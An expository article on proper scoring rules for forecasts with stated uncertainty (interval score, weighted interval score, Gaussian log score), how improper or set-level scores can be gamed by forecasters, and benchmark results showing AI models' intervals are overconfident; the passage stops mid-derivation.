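# Scoring forecasts that come with their own confidence intervals, and how the scores can be gamed

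## What it means to score a forecast that states its own uncertainty

Many forecasting competitions and benchmarks ask each participant to estimate an unknown quantity and to state how far off that estimate may be. Once the true value is known, the organiser gives each participant a score based on both answers and ranks them by it. The organiser can easily grade the estimate by its distance from the true value, but the stated uncertainty is harder to grade. One outcome seldom proves it right or wrong, and a participant who knows the scoring formula may get a better score by misstating their beliefs.

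*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks AI models how large the silver supply deficit will be in 2025, in millions of ounces. Suppose a participant answers 120, with a 90% interval from 80 to 160. The actual figure was 117.6, so the estimate was off by 2.4 and the interval contained the truth. An interval from 115 to 125 would also have contained it, and would have been much more useful to a silver buyer. An interval from 0 to 1,000 would have contained it too, but would have been almost useless to the buyer. If the deficit had been 170, the miss would not have shown that the participant was wrong to give the interval from 80 to 160, because a 90% interval should miss one time in ten.

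### The forms in which organisers ask for uncertainty

The silver question asks for an interval at a fixed level, which means the organiser sets a probability, called the nominal level, and the participant supplies the two ends. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a particle physics contest that asked for 68.27% intervals around a quantity measuring how often Higgs bosons appear in simulated collisions. (In a normal distribution, 68.27% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) The level has to be stated because otherwise nobody can say how often the intervals should contain the true value. For example, when someone asked the model GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it answered about 4.76 million and gave only a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no probability attached.

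Astronomers running the challenges for Ariel, a space telescope for studying planets around other stars, ask for an estimate with a standard deviation. In the *NeurIPS 2024 Ariel Data Challenge* (2025), participants had to give 283 estimates for each planet, one per wavelength of light, with an uncertainty for each. If the organiser reads each pair as a normal distribution, the pair determines the intervals. A 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, so 80 to 160 around 120 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24. The normal shape is an extra assumption, and a participant who thinks a large surprise is more likely upward than downward cannot express that.

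A forecaster can express uncertainty as a set of quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked for a median and eleven central intervals, or 23 quantiles in all. Earlier influenza challenges had asked for probabilities over preset bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that counts in a new outbreak vary so much between places and weeks that sensible bins may be impossible to fix in advance. Recent tests of AI models also use quantiles. *Argo-Bench* (2026) uses the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of business figures, and *CivWorldBench* (2026) grades quantile forecasts about simulated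 civilizations.

In the loosest format, participants attach a confidence weight of their choice to each prediction, and the organiser counts errors in proportion to it. A weight of 7 is not a probability, and no outcome can contradict it. *Lessons Learned from the 1st ARIEL Machine Learning Challenge* (2020) describes a contest in which some errors also counted for more than others, but the organisers set the weights and kept them secret, so participants could not exploit them.

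### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Benchmarks tend to mix up three kinds of interval that statisticians distinguish. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the fixed true value in 95% of repeated samples. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013), written for physicists, describes this coverage as a property of the technique, not of any single measurement. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes much of the misreading to the name and suggests that "coverage procedure" would be more accurate. A 95% credible interval does express belief about the case at hand, since it contains 95% of someone's probability for the unknown value. A prediction interval is for a future observation. Thousands of rolls of a die give a precise estimate of its average, about 3.5, but the prediction interval for the next roll still runs from about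 1 to 6.

Most benchmark participants are stating beliefs, even if the prompt calls them something else. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) ask AI models for a "confidence interval" on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, but concede in an appendix that they are really looking at a credible interval. The loose wording has little effect on the grading, because the organiser counts how many intervals contain the truth either way. The Higgs contest uses "confidence interval" in the stricter physicists' sense and runs each method on many simulated experiments to see how often its intervals contain the truth. The term "stated interval" covers all of these.

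### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven AI models of late 2025 and early 2026 for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions. Coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%. Chance alone moves the coverage of 1,000 independent 90% intervals by about one percentage point, so it does not explain the shortfall. Later models do not clearly do better. On one group of 32 series in *Argo-Bench*, the models' 80% intervals contained the outcome 44.7% of the time, while the interval of a simple no-change forecast did so for 21 of the 32 (66%).

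Calibration is the broader idea that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated participant's 50% intervals contain the outcome half the time, and their 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time. Epstein and colleagues asked the small model GPT-4o-mini for intervals at 90%, 95% and 99%. Coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the stated level. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals or distributions are, and anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known.

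Ranking participants by how close their coverage comes to the nominal level can reward answers that contain no information. Suppose a contest asks for 90% intervals on ten questions. One participant gives nine intervals from minus infinity to plus infinity and a tenth so narrow that it is practically certain to miss, which gives a coverage of exactly 90% every time. An honest participant with perfectly calibrated intervals does worse on this measure. If the questions are independent, the honest participant gets exactly nine hits with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 39%, ten hits with probability 35%, and eight or fewer with probability 26%. The uninformative answers therefore win about 61% of contests and tie the rest.

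Coverage can mislead even when nobody is cheating. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), 98 of 100 test intervals contained the gap the method was predicting. But the intervals were about 0.94 wide, which is large compared with the gaps themselves, so they could hardly show whether a gap was close to zero.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, a principle most of the field now follows. Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a signal from a standard normal distribution, then an outcome from a normal distribution centred on that signal with variance 1. The ideal forecaster sees the signal and reports the right distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores the signal and always reports the long-run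 spread of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster sees the signal but blends the right distribution with a second one, shifted by one unit up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after the researcher who devised it, assigns each round to one of three students. Two are biased in opposite directions, and the third overstates the uncertainty.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
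|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Coverage cannot tell the four apart. Width can, and it puts the ideal forecaster first.

Aiming for the narrowest intervals with the right overall coverage is different from following this principle, and worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series whose next value is much harder to predict at some moments than at others, and compared methods for producing 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. Intervals from the true distribution covered 95.01% of outcomes with an average width of 4.00. A method designed to minimise average width covered 94.98% with an average width of only 3.79. It did this by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, because that is where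 each miss reduces the total width most. This is the ten-question trick again, but here it results from minimising width rather than from an attempt to cheat. The true distribution did better on the interval score, which penalises both width and the distance of every miss, scoring 9.55 against 10.64 (lower is better).

### Proper scores

A scoring rule is a formula that takes one forecast and one outcome and returns a number. Write S(F, y) for the score when the participant reports F and the value y occurs. Before the outcome is known, a participant who believes that it follows the distribution G can work out an expected score for any report they might make, by averaging S(F, y) over the outcomes with the probabilities in G. Call that average S(F, G). If low scores are good, the rule is proper when

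S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

so that no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper when only the honest report reaches the minimum. The word "strictly" matters, because a rule that gives everybody zero is proper too.

A single probability shows the difference between a proper scoring rule and an improper one. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70% chance that the silver deficit will exceed 100 million ounces. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the deficit exceeds that amount and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% to 0.30. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, and reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30. Under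 that rule, any participant who thinks the event is more likely than not gets the lowest expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

When a format asks for only part of a belief, honesty means reporting that part correctly. An honest participant asked for a central 90% interval gives the 5% and 95% quantiles of their belief, and the score does not assess the rest. The report can be honest even if the belief is inaccurate. Under a proper score, honest reporting gives participants the best expected score according to their own beliefs, but it may not be the best strategy for those who care about something else, such as finishing first.

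Authors differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, while Gneiting and colleagues treat them as penalties. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the forecast evaluation library scoringrules, also treats them as penalties. In what follows, lower is better, except where a competition publishes a score for which higher is better, as the Higgs and Ariel challenges do.

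### Scoring question by question, or over the whole set

An organiser with a thousand questions can score each one separately and average the results. If the rule is proper for one question, the average is proper too, because the expected average score is the average of the expected scores, and a participant's answer to one question affects only that question's score. Bracher and colleagues recommend sums and averages for this reason.

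The other way is to compute summary figures for the whole set of intervals and score those. The Higgs contest takes the average width of all the intervals and their overall coverage, and combines the two numbers in one formula. A hit on one question can then offset a miss on another, and the ten-question trick works only because of this.

Measures of calibration have the same weakness. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of yes-or-no events in groups of three, each made up of a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over a long series the tosses will not split exactly evenly, and the usual measures penalise the forecaster for the imbalance. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss, but then uses the result to choose a second event to call 50%.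 After heads they choose the event that cannot happen, and after tails the one that must. Exactly half of the events they call 50% then happen, so they score as perfectly calibrated by misstating something they knew for certain. Under the Brier score, which is averaged question by question, the same strategy adds a penalty of 0.25 in every group and gains nothing.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that under the measures in use before theirs, replacing all of one's forecasts with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, and often reduces it. They then construct a measure that honest forecasts do minimise in expectation. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a random threshold, adds up the errors within each group, and squares the sums. A score computed on the whole set of forecasts can therefore be truthful,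 but each such formula needs its own proof. Organisers still have a reason to want such a score, because a proper score never falls to zero for an honest forecaster of coin tosses and so cannot separate poor calibration from unpredictability.

Skill scores are often built from a proper score, so it is easy to overlook that they can be improper. A skill score divides a participant's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single event is 10% and a participant believes the probability is 30%. Under the Brier score, the skill is 1 minus the participant's penalty divided by the reference's penalty, and higher is better. The reference's penalty is 0.81 if the event happens but only 0.01 if it does not, so dividing by it greatly magnifies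 the participant's penalty in the second case. Reporting the honest 30% gives an expected skill of about −5.5, while reporting 0.5% gives about +0.63. The distortion can be large with a handful of questions, but it fades when the organiser takes the ratio of totals over many independent questions, because the denominator then hardly depends on any one outcome.

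## Scoring an interval by its width and its misses

The interval score combines an interval's width and its misses in one formula. If the interval runs from l to u, its nominal level is 1 − α and the outcome is y, the score is

S(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)₊ + (2/α)(y − u)₊,

where (x)₊ stands for x when x is positive and for zero otherwise. A hit costs only the width. A miss costs the width plus the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, multiplied by 2/α. That multiplier is 4 for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval, so a participant who claims more certainty pays more for the same miss.

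Here is how three 90% intervals for the silver deficit would score, first with the actual figure of 117.6 million ounces and then with a hypothetical surprise result of 170 million.

| 90% interval | Score if the deficit is 117.6 | Score if the deficit is 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 to 125 | 10 | 910 |
| 80 to 160 | 80 | 280 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An unlimited interval scores infinity, so the ten-question trick comes last under this score.

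I. R. Dunsmore proposed a version of the formula in 1968 and Robert Winkler proposed another in 1972. Many authors call it the Winkler score. In the 2007 journal version of their article, Gneiting and Raftery derived it as a special case of a larger family of proper scores for quantiles. The meteorologists Hamill and Wilks had used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and wrote that they saw no obvious way to game it. The score cannot be gamed as long as the organiser fixes the level and the participant wants the best expected score.

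### Why the honest interval scores best

Suppose a participant is considering moving the lower end, l, of a 90% interval down by one unit, and believes the outcome has probability F(l) of being at or below l. The move adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome falls below the interval. It is worth making as long as 20 × F(l) is more than 1, which means the participant sees more than a 5% chance of an outcome below the interval.

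In general, the derivative of the expected score with respect to l is

−1 + (2/α)F(l),

which is zero when F(l) = α/2. The derivative with respect to u is 1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)), which is zero when F(u) = 1 − α/2. Both derivatives increase as the end moves up, so these are minimum points. At the 90% level the best report is therefore the participant's honest central interval.

If a participant's belief is a standard normal distribution, the honest 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645. Its width is 3.29 and its expected penalty for misses is 0.84, so its expected score is 4.13. Halving the width takes 1.64 off the score, but the interval then contains the outcome only 59% of the time and the expected penalty rises to 4.62, which brings the expected score to 6.27. Doubling the width almost removes the penalty, but the width alone then adds 6.58 to the score.

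Small misstatements are penalised much less. An interval 10% too narrow has an expected score of 4.19, and one 10% too wide has 4.18. An organiser would need more than 1,000 independent questions before the average gap in score between the honest interval and the one 10% too narrow exceeded twice its standard error. The score therefore gives participants a strong reason to avoid gross overconfidence but only a weak reason to correct a 10% error in width.

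Because the penalty for a miss grows with its distance from the interval, a model can have narrower intervals and coverage closer to the nominal level than another model, yet get a worse interval score. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) compares models that predict day-ahead power prices in Great Britain. A quantile regression forest, which estimates quantiles from many decision trees, produced 90% intervals that averaged 36.6 pounds per megawatt-hour wide and contained 91.7% of 324 prices. A competing model's intervals averaged only 32.5 pounds wide and contained 89.5%, but its interval score was worse, at 51.2 against the forest's 47.8. Subtracting the widths leaves average penalties of 18.7 for the competitor and 11.2 for the forest, which means that the competitor's misses averaged about 8.90 pounds and the forest's about 6.70. The competitor had only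 34 misses and the forest 27, so a few extreme prices may have decided the order, and the two models did not differ significantly on a proper score for the whole distribution.

### Central intervals and shortest intervals

A participant asked for a 90% interval might reasonably give the shortest range that holds 90% of their probability, which differs from the central interval if their belief is lopsided. Suppose they think that a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. Short waits are the most likely, so the shortest 90% interval runs from zero to 2.30 hours, while the central one runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours. The shortest interval has a worse expected interval score than the central one, 4.30 against 3.97, even though it is narrower. A participant who honestly reports the shortest interval therefore loses points because the organiser is scoring the central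 one.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that for broad classes of beliefs, no score makes the shortest interval the uniquely best report. One of its examples shows why. Suppose a participant puts 90% of their probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5, so their shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Suppose they then mix in a tiny amount of a second belief, which spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2. The range from 0 to 1 now holds slightly less than 90%, so the shortest 90% interval becomes 0 to 2. But an expected score is an average over outcomes, so it changes only slightly when the probabilities do. If 0 to 1 had a clearly better expected score than 0 to 2 before the change, it still does after a small enough change, even though it is no longer the correct interval.

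The example relies on a belief with a gap between 1 and 2. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists for some smoother families, including mixtures of normal distributions. The two kinds of interval coincide if the belief is symmetric with a single peak, but they differ for quantities with a long upper tail, such as prices and death counts. The organiser can avoid the confusion by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Qin and Andriushchenko prompted AI models for a prediction interval with a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, without specifying that the interval should be central.

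An organiser can also fix the width and let participants choose only where to put the interval. Counting hits is then a proper score, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is essentially the only one. But the answer no longer shows how uncertain the participant is.

A smaller difficulty is that a perfect forecaster of small counts can show coverage well above the nominal level. Suppose a count has probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of being 0, 1, 2 and 3. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all valid central 80% intervals, each with an expected score of 3, but their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. An organiser would therefore be mistaken to read the high coverage as excessive caution, though comparisons by interval score remain valid.

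### Units and the logarithmic scale

The interval score has the same units as the quantity being forecast. One of Qin and Andriushchenko's questions is how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year, and the answer is 300 billion dollars. An interval from 250 to 350 billion dollars scores 100 if the organiser records the answer in billions and 100 billion if it is recorded in dollars. The choice of units doesn't affect the ranking on that question alone, because it multiplies every participant's score by the same factor. But in an average over 1,000 questions, this one would practically decide the ranking if it were scored in dollars.

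Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of both ends and of the outcome before computing the score. Forecasters should still report the same interval, because taking logarithms preserves quantiles. Someone who sees a 5% chance that the deficit is below 80 also sees a 5% chance that its logarithm is below the logarithm of 80. The score now depends on ratios. An interval from 80 to 160 adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to the score, and so does one from 8 million to 16 million. Missing by a factor of two adds 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9, at the 90% level. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, a forum post that suggests the interval score for practising calibration with trivia cards, also recommends taking logarithms for questions with positive answers. The method doesn't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, and a lower end of exactly zero would make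 the interval infinitely wide.

Both scales are proper, but they can rank the same answers differently. Suppose one participant said 10 to 90, another said 110 to 200, and the outcome is 100. Both missed by 10. In the original units, the first participant scores 280 and the second 290, so the first wins. On the logarithmic scale, the first scores 4.30 and the second 2.50, so the second wins, mainly because the range from 10 to 90 spans a factor of nine.

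An organiser cannot choose a scale on mathematical grounds alone. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, under mild conditions, every strictly proper score for central intervals applies some increasing function to each end and to the outcome. If the score must also treat both ends alike and stay the same when a constant is added to all the numbers, the original interval score is the only option. Bracher and colleagues defend the original scale for epidemics when they argue against percentage errors. They think that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalised more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, whereas a logarithmic scale penalises both equally. Their argument is convincing for deaths, which add up across places, but weaker for a benchmark that mixes silver, climate finance and air crashes, where the size of a number is unrelated to the importance of the question.

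### Several intervals at once

A single 90% interval leaves most of a belief unscored. The weighted interval score combines a median m with K central intervals at different levels:

WIS = [½|y − m| + (α₁/2)S₁ + … + (α_K/2)S_K] / (K + ½),

where S₁ to S_K are the interval scores at the K levels. Multiplying an interval score by α/2 cancels the multiplier on its penalty, so missing by one unit costs 1 at every level and only the charge for width varies. Bracher and colleagues explain that with many evenly spaced levels the result approaches the continuous ranked probability score, which grades a whole distribution. Without any intervals it is simply the absolute error of the median.

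Suppose the silver participant gives a median of 120, a 50% interval from 104 to 136 and a 90% interval from 80 to 160. If the deficit is 117.6, the terms for the median and the two intervals are 1.2, 8 and 4, and dividing their sum by 2.5 gives a score of 5.28. If the deficit is 170, the terms are 25, 42 and 14, and the score is 32.4. A participant who answered 120 with no uncertainty would score 2.4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Lower scores are better, so stating uncertainty makes the score slightly worse when the estimate is close but much better when it is far off.

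The score also splits into parts that a forecaster can use. Of the 32.4 points, 4.8 come from the widths of the intervals and 27.6 from underprediction, because the outcome lay above the median and both intervals. None come from overprediction. Bracher and colleagues apply the split to two models from the 2016/2017 season of FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA, a standard time-series model, had larger penalties for misses and scored 0.35 percentage points, against 0.25 for the other model, KCDE. Coverage alone would have favored SARIMA, because its 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, which is closer to the nominal level than KCDE's 100%.

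The COVID-19 Forecast Hub made the weighted interval score prominent. Every team had to use the same levels, from 10% to 98%, for every target, so the organisers could apply one formula to all the forecasts. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Energy forecasters had already used one half of it, computed from 99 percentiles, in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014. The 2018 M4 contest for general time series used a rescaled version of the interval score.

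The Hub had good reason not to choose the harsher logarithmic score. That score depends on the probability a forecast assigned to the value that occurred, and 23 quantiles do not determine that probability when the value lies outside the outermost quantiles. Bracher and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated team forecasting for more than 50 states and territories would have about one such outcome every week.

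They also argue that the distance between a forecast and the outcome matters to the people who use the forecast. In their example, 190 patients need hospital beds on a day for which one forecast predicted about 60 and another about 80. The second forecast was narrower and gave the actual number a slightly lower probability. But its 95% quantile was 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first, so a hospital that planned for that quantile would have been better prepared with the second forecast. The second forecast has the better weighted interval score, at 87.8 against 103.9, while the first has the better logarithmic score.

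This choice makes the scoring lenient towards forecasts that understate the chance of extremes. When Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 FluSight models, two of them, both named FluOutlook, did comparatively well on the weighted interval score and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. Their central estimates were fairly accurate, but their distributions were too narrow. Under a proper score, forecasters can't expect to gain by understating the tails, but the expected penalty for doing so may be small.

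### What happens if participants choose the level

Roger Cooke objected to this kind of scoring in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022). He considers an expert who thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The expert's central interval at level 1 − α has width 1 − α and an expected penalty of α/2, so its expected score is 1 − α/2. This score improves as the level falls, so an expert who is free to choose the level will choose a low one.

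| Claimed level | Expected score | Expected score × α/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.048 |
| 80% | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 2% | 0.510 | 0.250 |

All of these intervals are honest, since they come from the same belief, and Cooke sees little reason to prefer any of them. Yet the expected score, where lower is better, falls from 0.95 at the 90% level towards 0.5 as the interval shrinks to a point. An expert can also beat the honest 90% interval by being dishonest. Reporting the single point 0.5 and claiming that it has a 40% chance of being right gives an expected score of 0.833.

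The problem arises with any continuous belief, not only the flat one. The expected score of the honest interval equals the average outcome in the top α/2 of the distribution minus the average in the bottom α/2. Lowering the confidence level brings less extreme outcomes into both tails, so the difference shrinks. With a standard normal belief, the expected score is 5.78 at the 99% level, 4.13 at 90% and 2.54 at 50%.

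The last column of the table shows that multiplying the score by α/2, as the weighted interval score does, reverses the incentive. The expected score then falls towards zero as the claimed level rises towards 100%, so the best policy is to give an enormous interval and claim near certainty. Dividing the score by 1 − α/2 instead would make every level equally attractive to the expert with the flat belief. But an expert with a normal belief would then expect a score of 4.34 at the 90% level and about 3.2 at the lowest levels, and would again choose a low level. Participants' beliefs have different shapes, so no multiplier can work for all of them.

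The remedy is to fix the confidence level instead of letting participants choose it. Cooke concedes that a fixed level of 90% blocks the single-point trick, because the expected score for reporting a single point then worsens from 0.833 to 5. Averaging over a fixed set of levels also works, because participants cannot improve their expected score by misreporting any of the intervals. The Hub fixed its levels, so the objection does not apply to its scores. It would apply to a benchmark that let participants omit some levels and averaged over the rest, or to one that let them choose the confidence level of an interval.

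Another reason to state the confidence level when asking AI models for intervals is that their coverage can fall without it. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% from their prompt and changed nothing else, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their average scores on the logarithmic scale rose from 7.32 to 11.44 and from 7.00 to 10.71, respectively.

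### Calibration across a set of questions

Cooke also objects to any score that grades questions one at a time and adds up the results. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Under the Brier score, for example, heads and tails bring the same penalty, so the total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though 100 heads would be strong evidence that the expert was wrong about the coin.

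The example is correct, but it is a weaker objection than it first seems. If the expert had to give all 100 probabilities in advance, 50% might have been the right answer to each question even for someone who suspected a two-headed or two-tailed coin and did not know which. The questions did not cover how the tosses were related, so the score could not measure whether the expert understood that. If the expert could see each result before forecasting the next, a rival who switched to 90% after ten heads would get a penalty of 0.01 per toss, while the expert's would stay at 0.25. Comparing their totals would then show the expert's mistake, though a single total still would not.

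With intervals, the outcomes do affect the total, but different faults can produce the same total. Suppose one participant gives twenty 90% intervals of width 10 and misses two outcomes by 5 each, while another gives twenty of width 20 and never misses. Both average exactly 20, but the first participant's coverage is 90% and the second's is 100%, so judging whose stated level to believe requires the coverage as well as the score. Replacing the average with a measure of calibration would bring back the strategies described earlier, in which participants misstate some answers to balance the record. Reporting coverage next to the score, but not ranking anyone by coverage, avoids this. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of forecasts of the carbon emissions from electricity, cites the COVID-19 Forecast Hub as an example of using both measures.

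Cooke's concern is more serious when an organiser uses past scores to weight each expert in a combined forecast. Experts with good scores but poor coverage could then make the combined forecast overconfident, depending on how the organiser combines them. Cooke prefers scoring rules that compare an expert's average probabilities with observed frequencies.

### Intervals stated by language models

Researchers can use the same formula to measure how much overconfidence worsens a score and whether a correction improves it. Epstein and colleagues built their benchmark, FermiEval, from rough-estimate questions set for Science Olympiad contests, with 500 questions for training and 500 for testing. Every answer is a power of ten, and the formula is applied to the exponent. The number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania is about 10¹³, so a 90% interval from 10¹¹ to 10¹² has width 1, misses by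 1 and scores 21. The main tests used small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

They tried two corrections. The first, conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals need to be. For each question, the researcher records how far the answer lies outside the stated interval, counting the distance as negative if the answer is inside. The researcher then sorts these distances and picks the one just large enough to cover the desired share of answers. With 500 questions and a 90% level, it is the 451st smallest. Moving both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount gives at least 90% coverage on average, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. The second correction uses the probabilities that the model assigns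 to different exponents as it begins its answer, instead of the interval it writes. It collects the most likely exponents until their probabilities add up to the desired level. Average interval scores for GPT-4o-mini were as follows.

| Level | Interval as stated | After conformal prediction | From the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
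| 99% | 237.6 | 109.0 | 191.0 |

Conformal prediction brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three models and cut their average score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. Reading the probabilities raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the 90% level from 63% to 85%, but its score got worse because the extra width and the remaining misses outweighed the gain in coverage. An organiser who looked only at coverage would not have noticed that the score got worse.

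Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only a random slice of its own distribution each time it answers. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even an interval meant to be almost certain to contain the true value cannot contain it much more than 65% of the time. This would explain why coverage barely rises when the prompt specifies a higher confidence level. Other causes could produce the same plateau, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

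Even large models can give 95% intervals that contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They chose figures that had to be computed from raw survey data, so that the models could not recall them. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. Conformal prediction, this time stretching each interval in proportion to its own width, brought most groups close to 95%. But each group had at most about 30 calibration questions, and with 30 questions a 95% guarantee depends entirely on the single worst error.

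More reasoning had mixed effects. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider intervals when they reasoned for longer but did not cover significantly more answers. Qin and Andriushchenko used questions about future events and supplied background information. In their tests, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% and improved its score from 7.45 to 6.74, while GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount. Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. Calibrated intervals should score worse at 95% than at 90%, but scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 improved as the requested level rose. Their intervals were so narrow that any request for more certainty helped.

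In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents analyse data sets and give 95% intervals for the effect of a treatment. Every model's coverage was below 95% on both exams. The easier exam produced only seven usable intervals per run, so a single miss lowers coverage to 86%. The harder exam is better evidence because it has 34 intervals per run.

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) applies the interval score to share prices. A model receives only information available at the time of the forecast, and gives the probability that a share will have risen by 15:55 New York time and an 80% interval for its return. The only results published so far are from a pilot with older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The pilot consists of 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on a single day in January 2025, and it tests no correction. The paper presents it as a check that the software works, but the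 coverage figures cast doubt on that. For several models the table gives a coverage of 0.83 from three forecasts. This cannot be the share of intervals that contained the outcome, which for three forecasts must be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in software agents that search the news and forecast events one day ahead. It uses a relative form of the weighted interval score, where lower is better. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, four agents scored between 0.87 and 0.92 and a fifth, MiroFlow, scored 4.15, so the same model can evidently produce very different intervals depending on the software around it. Chen and colleagues' own agent, running on Qwen3.8-Max, had the best score, 0.74, and they conclude that its intervals are tighter than those of its rivals. The score alone does not support that conclusion,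 because an agent can also lower it by missing less often or by smaller distances. The main results table gives neither widths nor coverage, so it does not show whether these newer systems are still overconfident.

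## Scoring an estimate with a standard deviation

An organiser who asks for an estimate and a standard deviation usually scores the pair by the logarithm of a normal density. Write x for the estimate, σ for the stated standard deviation and t for the true value. The normal curve centred on x has, at the true value, the log density

−½ ln(2π) − ½ ln σ² − (x − t)²/(2σ²).

Multiplying by −2 and dropping the constant turns this into a penalty:

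ln σ² + (x − t)²/σ².

Physicists call the error divided by the stated standard deviation, σ, the pull. The penalty is ln σ² plus the squared pull. If someone estimates the silver deficit at 120 with a σ of 24, the ln σ² term is 6.36. The actual figure was 117.6, so the squared pull adds only 0.01. A result of 170 would have added 4.34.

Changing the units adds the same amount to everyone's penalty, so the gaps between participants stay the same. For example, recording silver in ounces instead of millions of ounces raises each penalty by 27.6. An organiser can therefore average scores from questions about silver and climate finance without first taking logarithms, as the interval score would require.

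Some other natural-looking ways of combining an error with a σ are improper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that adds the squared error to σ², under which participants always do best by stating a σ of zero. Scoring by the density itself, without the logarithm, has the same flaw for a participant with a normal belief. If their honest σ is 1, they expect a density of 0.28 at the true value when they report 1, and 0.40 when they report a σ close to zero.

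### The σ with the lowest expected penalty

Let E be the squared error that a participant expects from their estimate. The expected penalty is ln σ² + E/σ², and its derivative with respect to σ² is

(σ² − E)/σ⁴.

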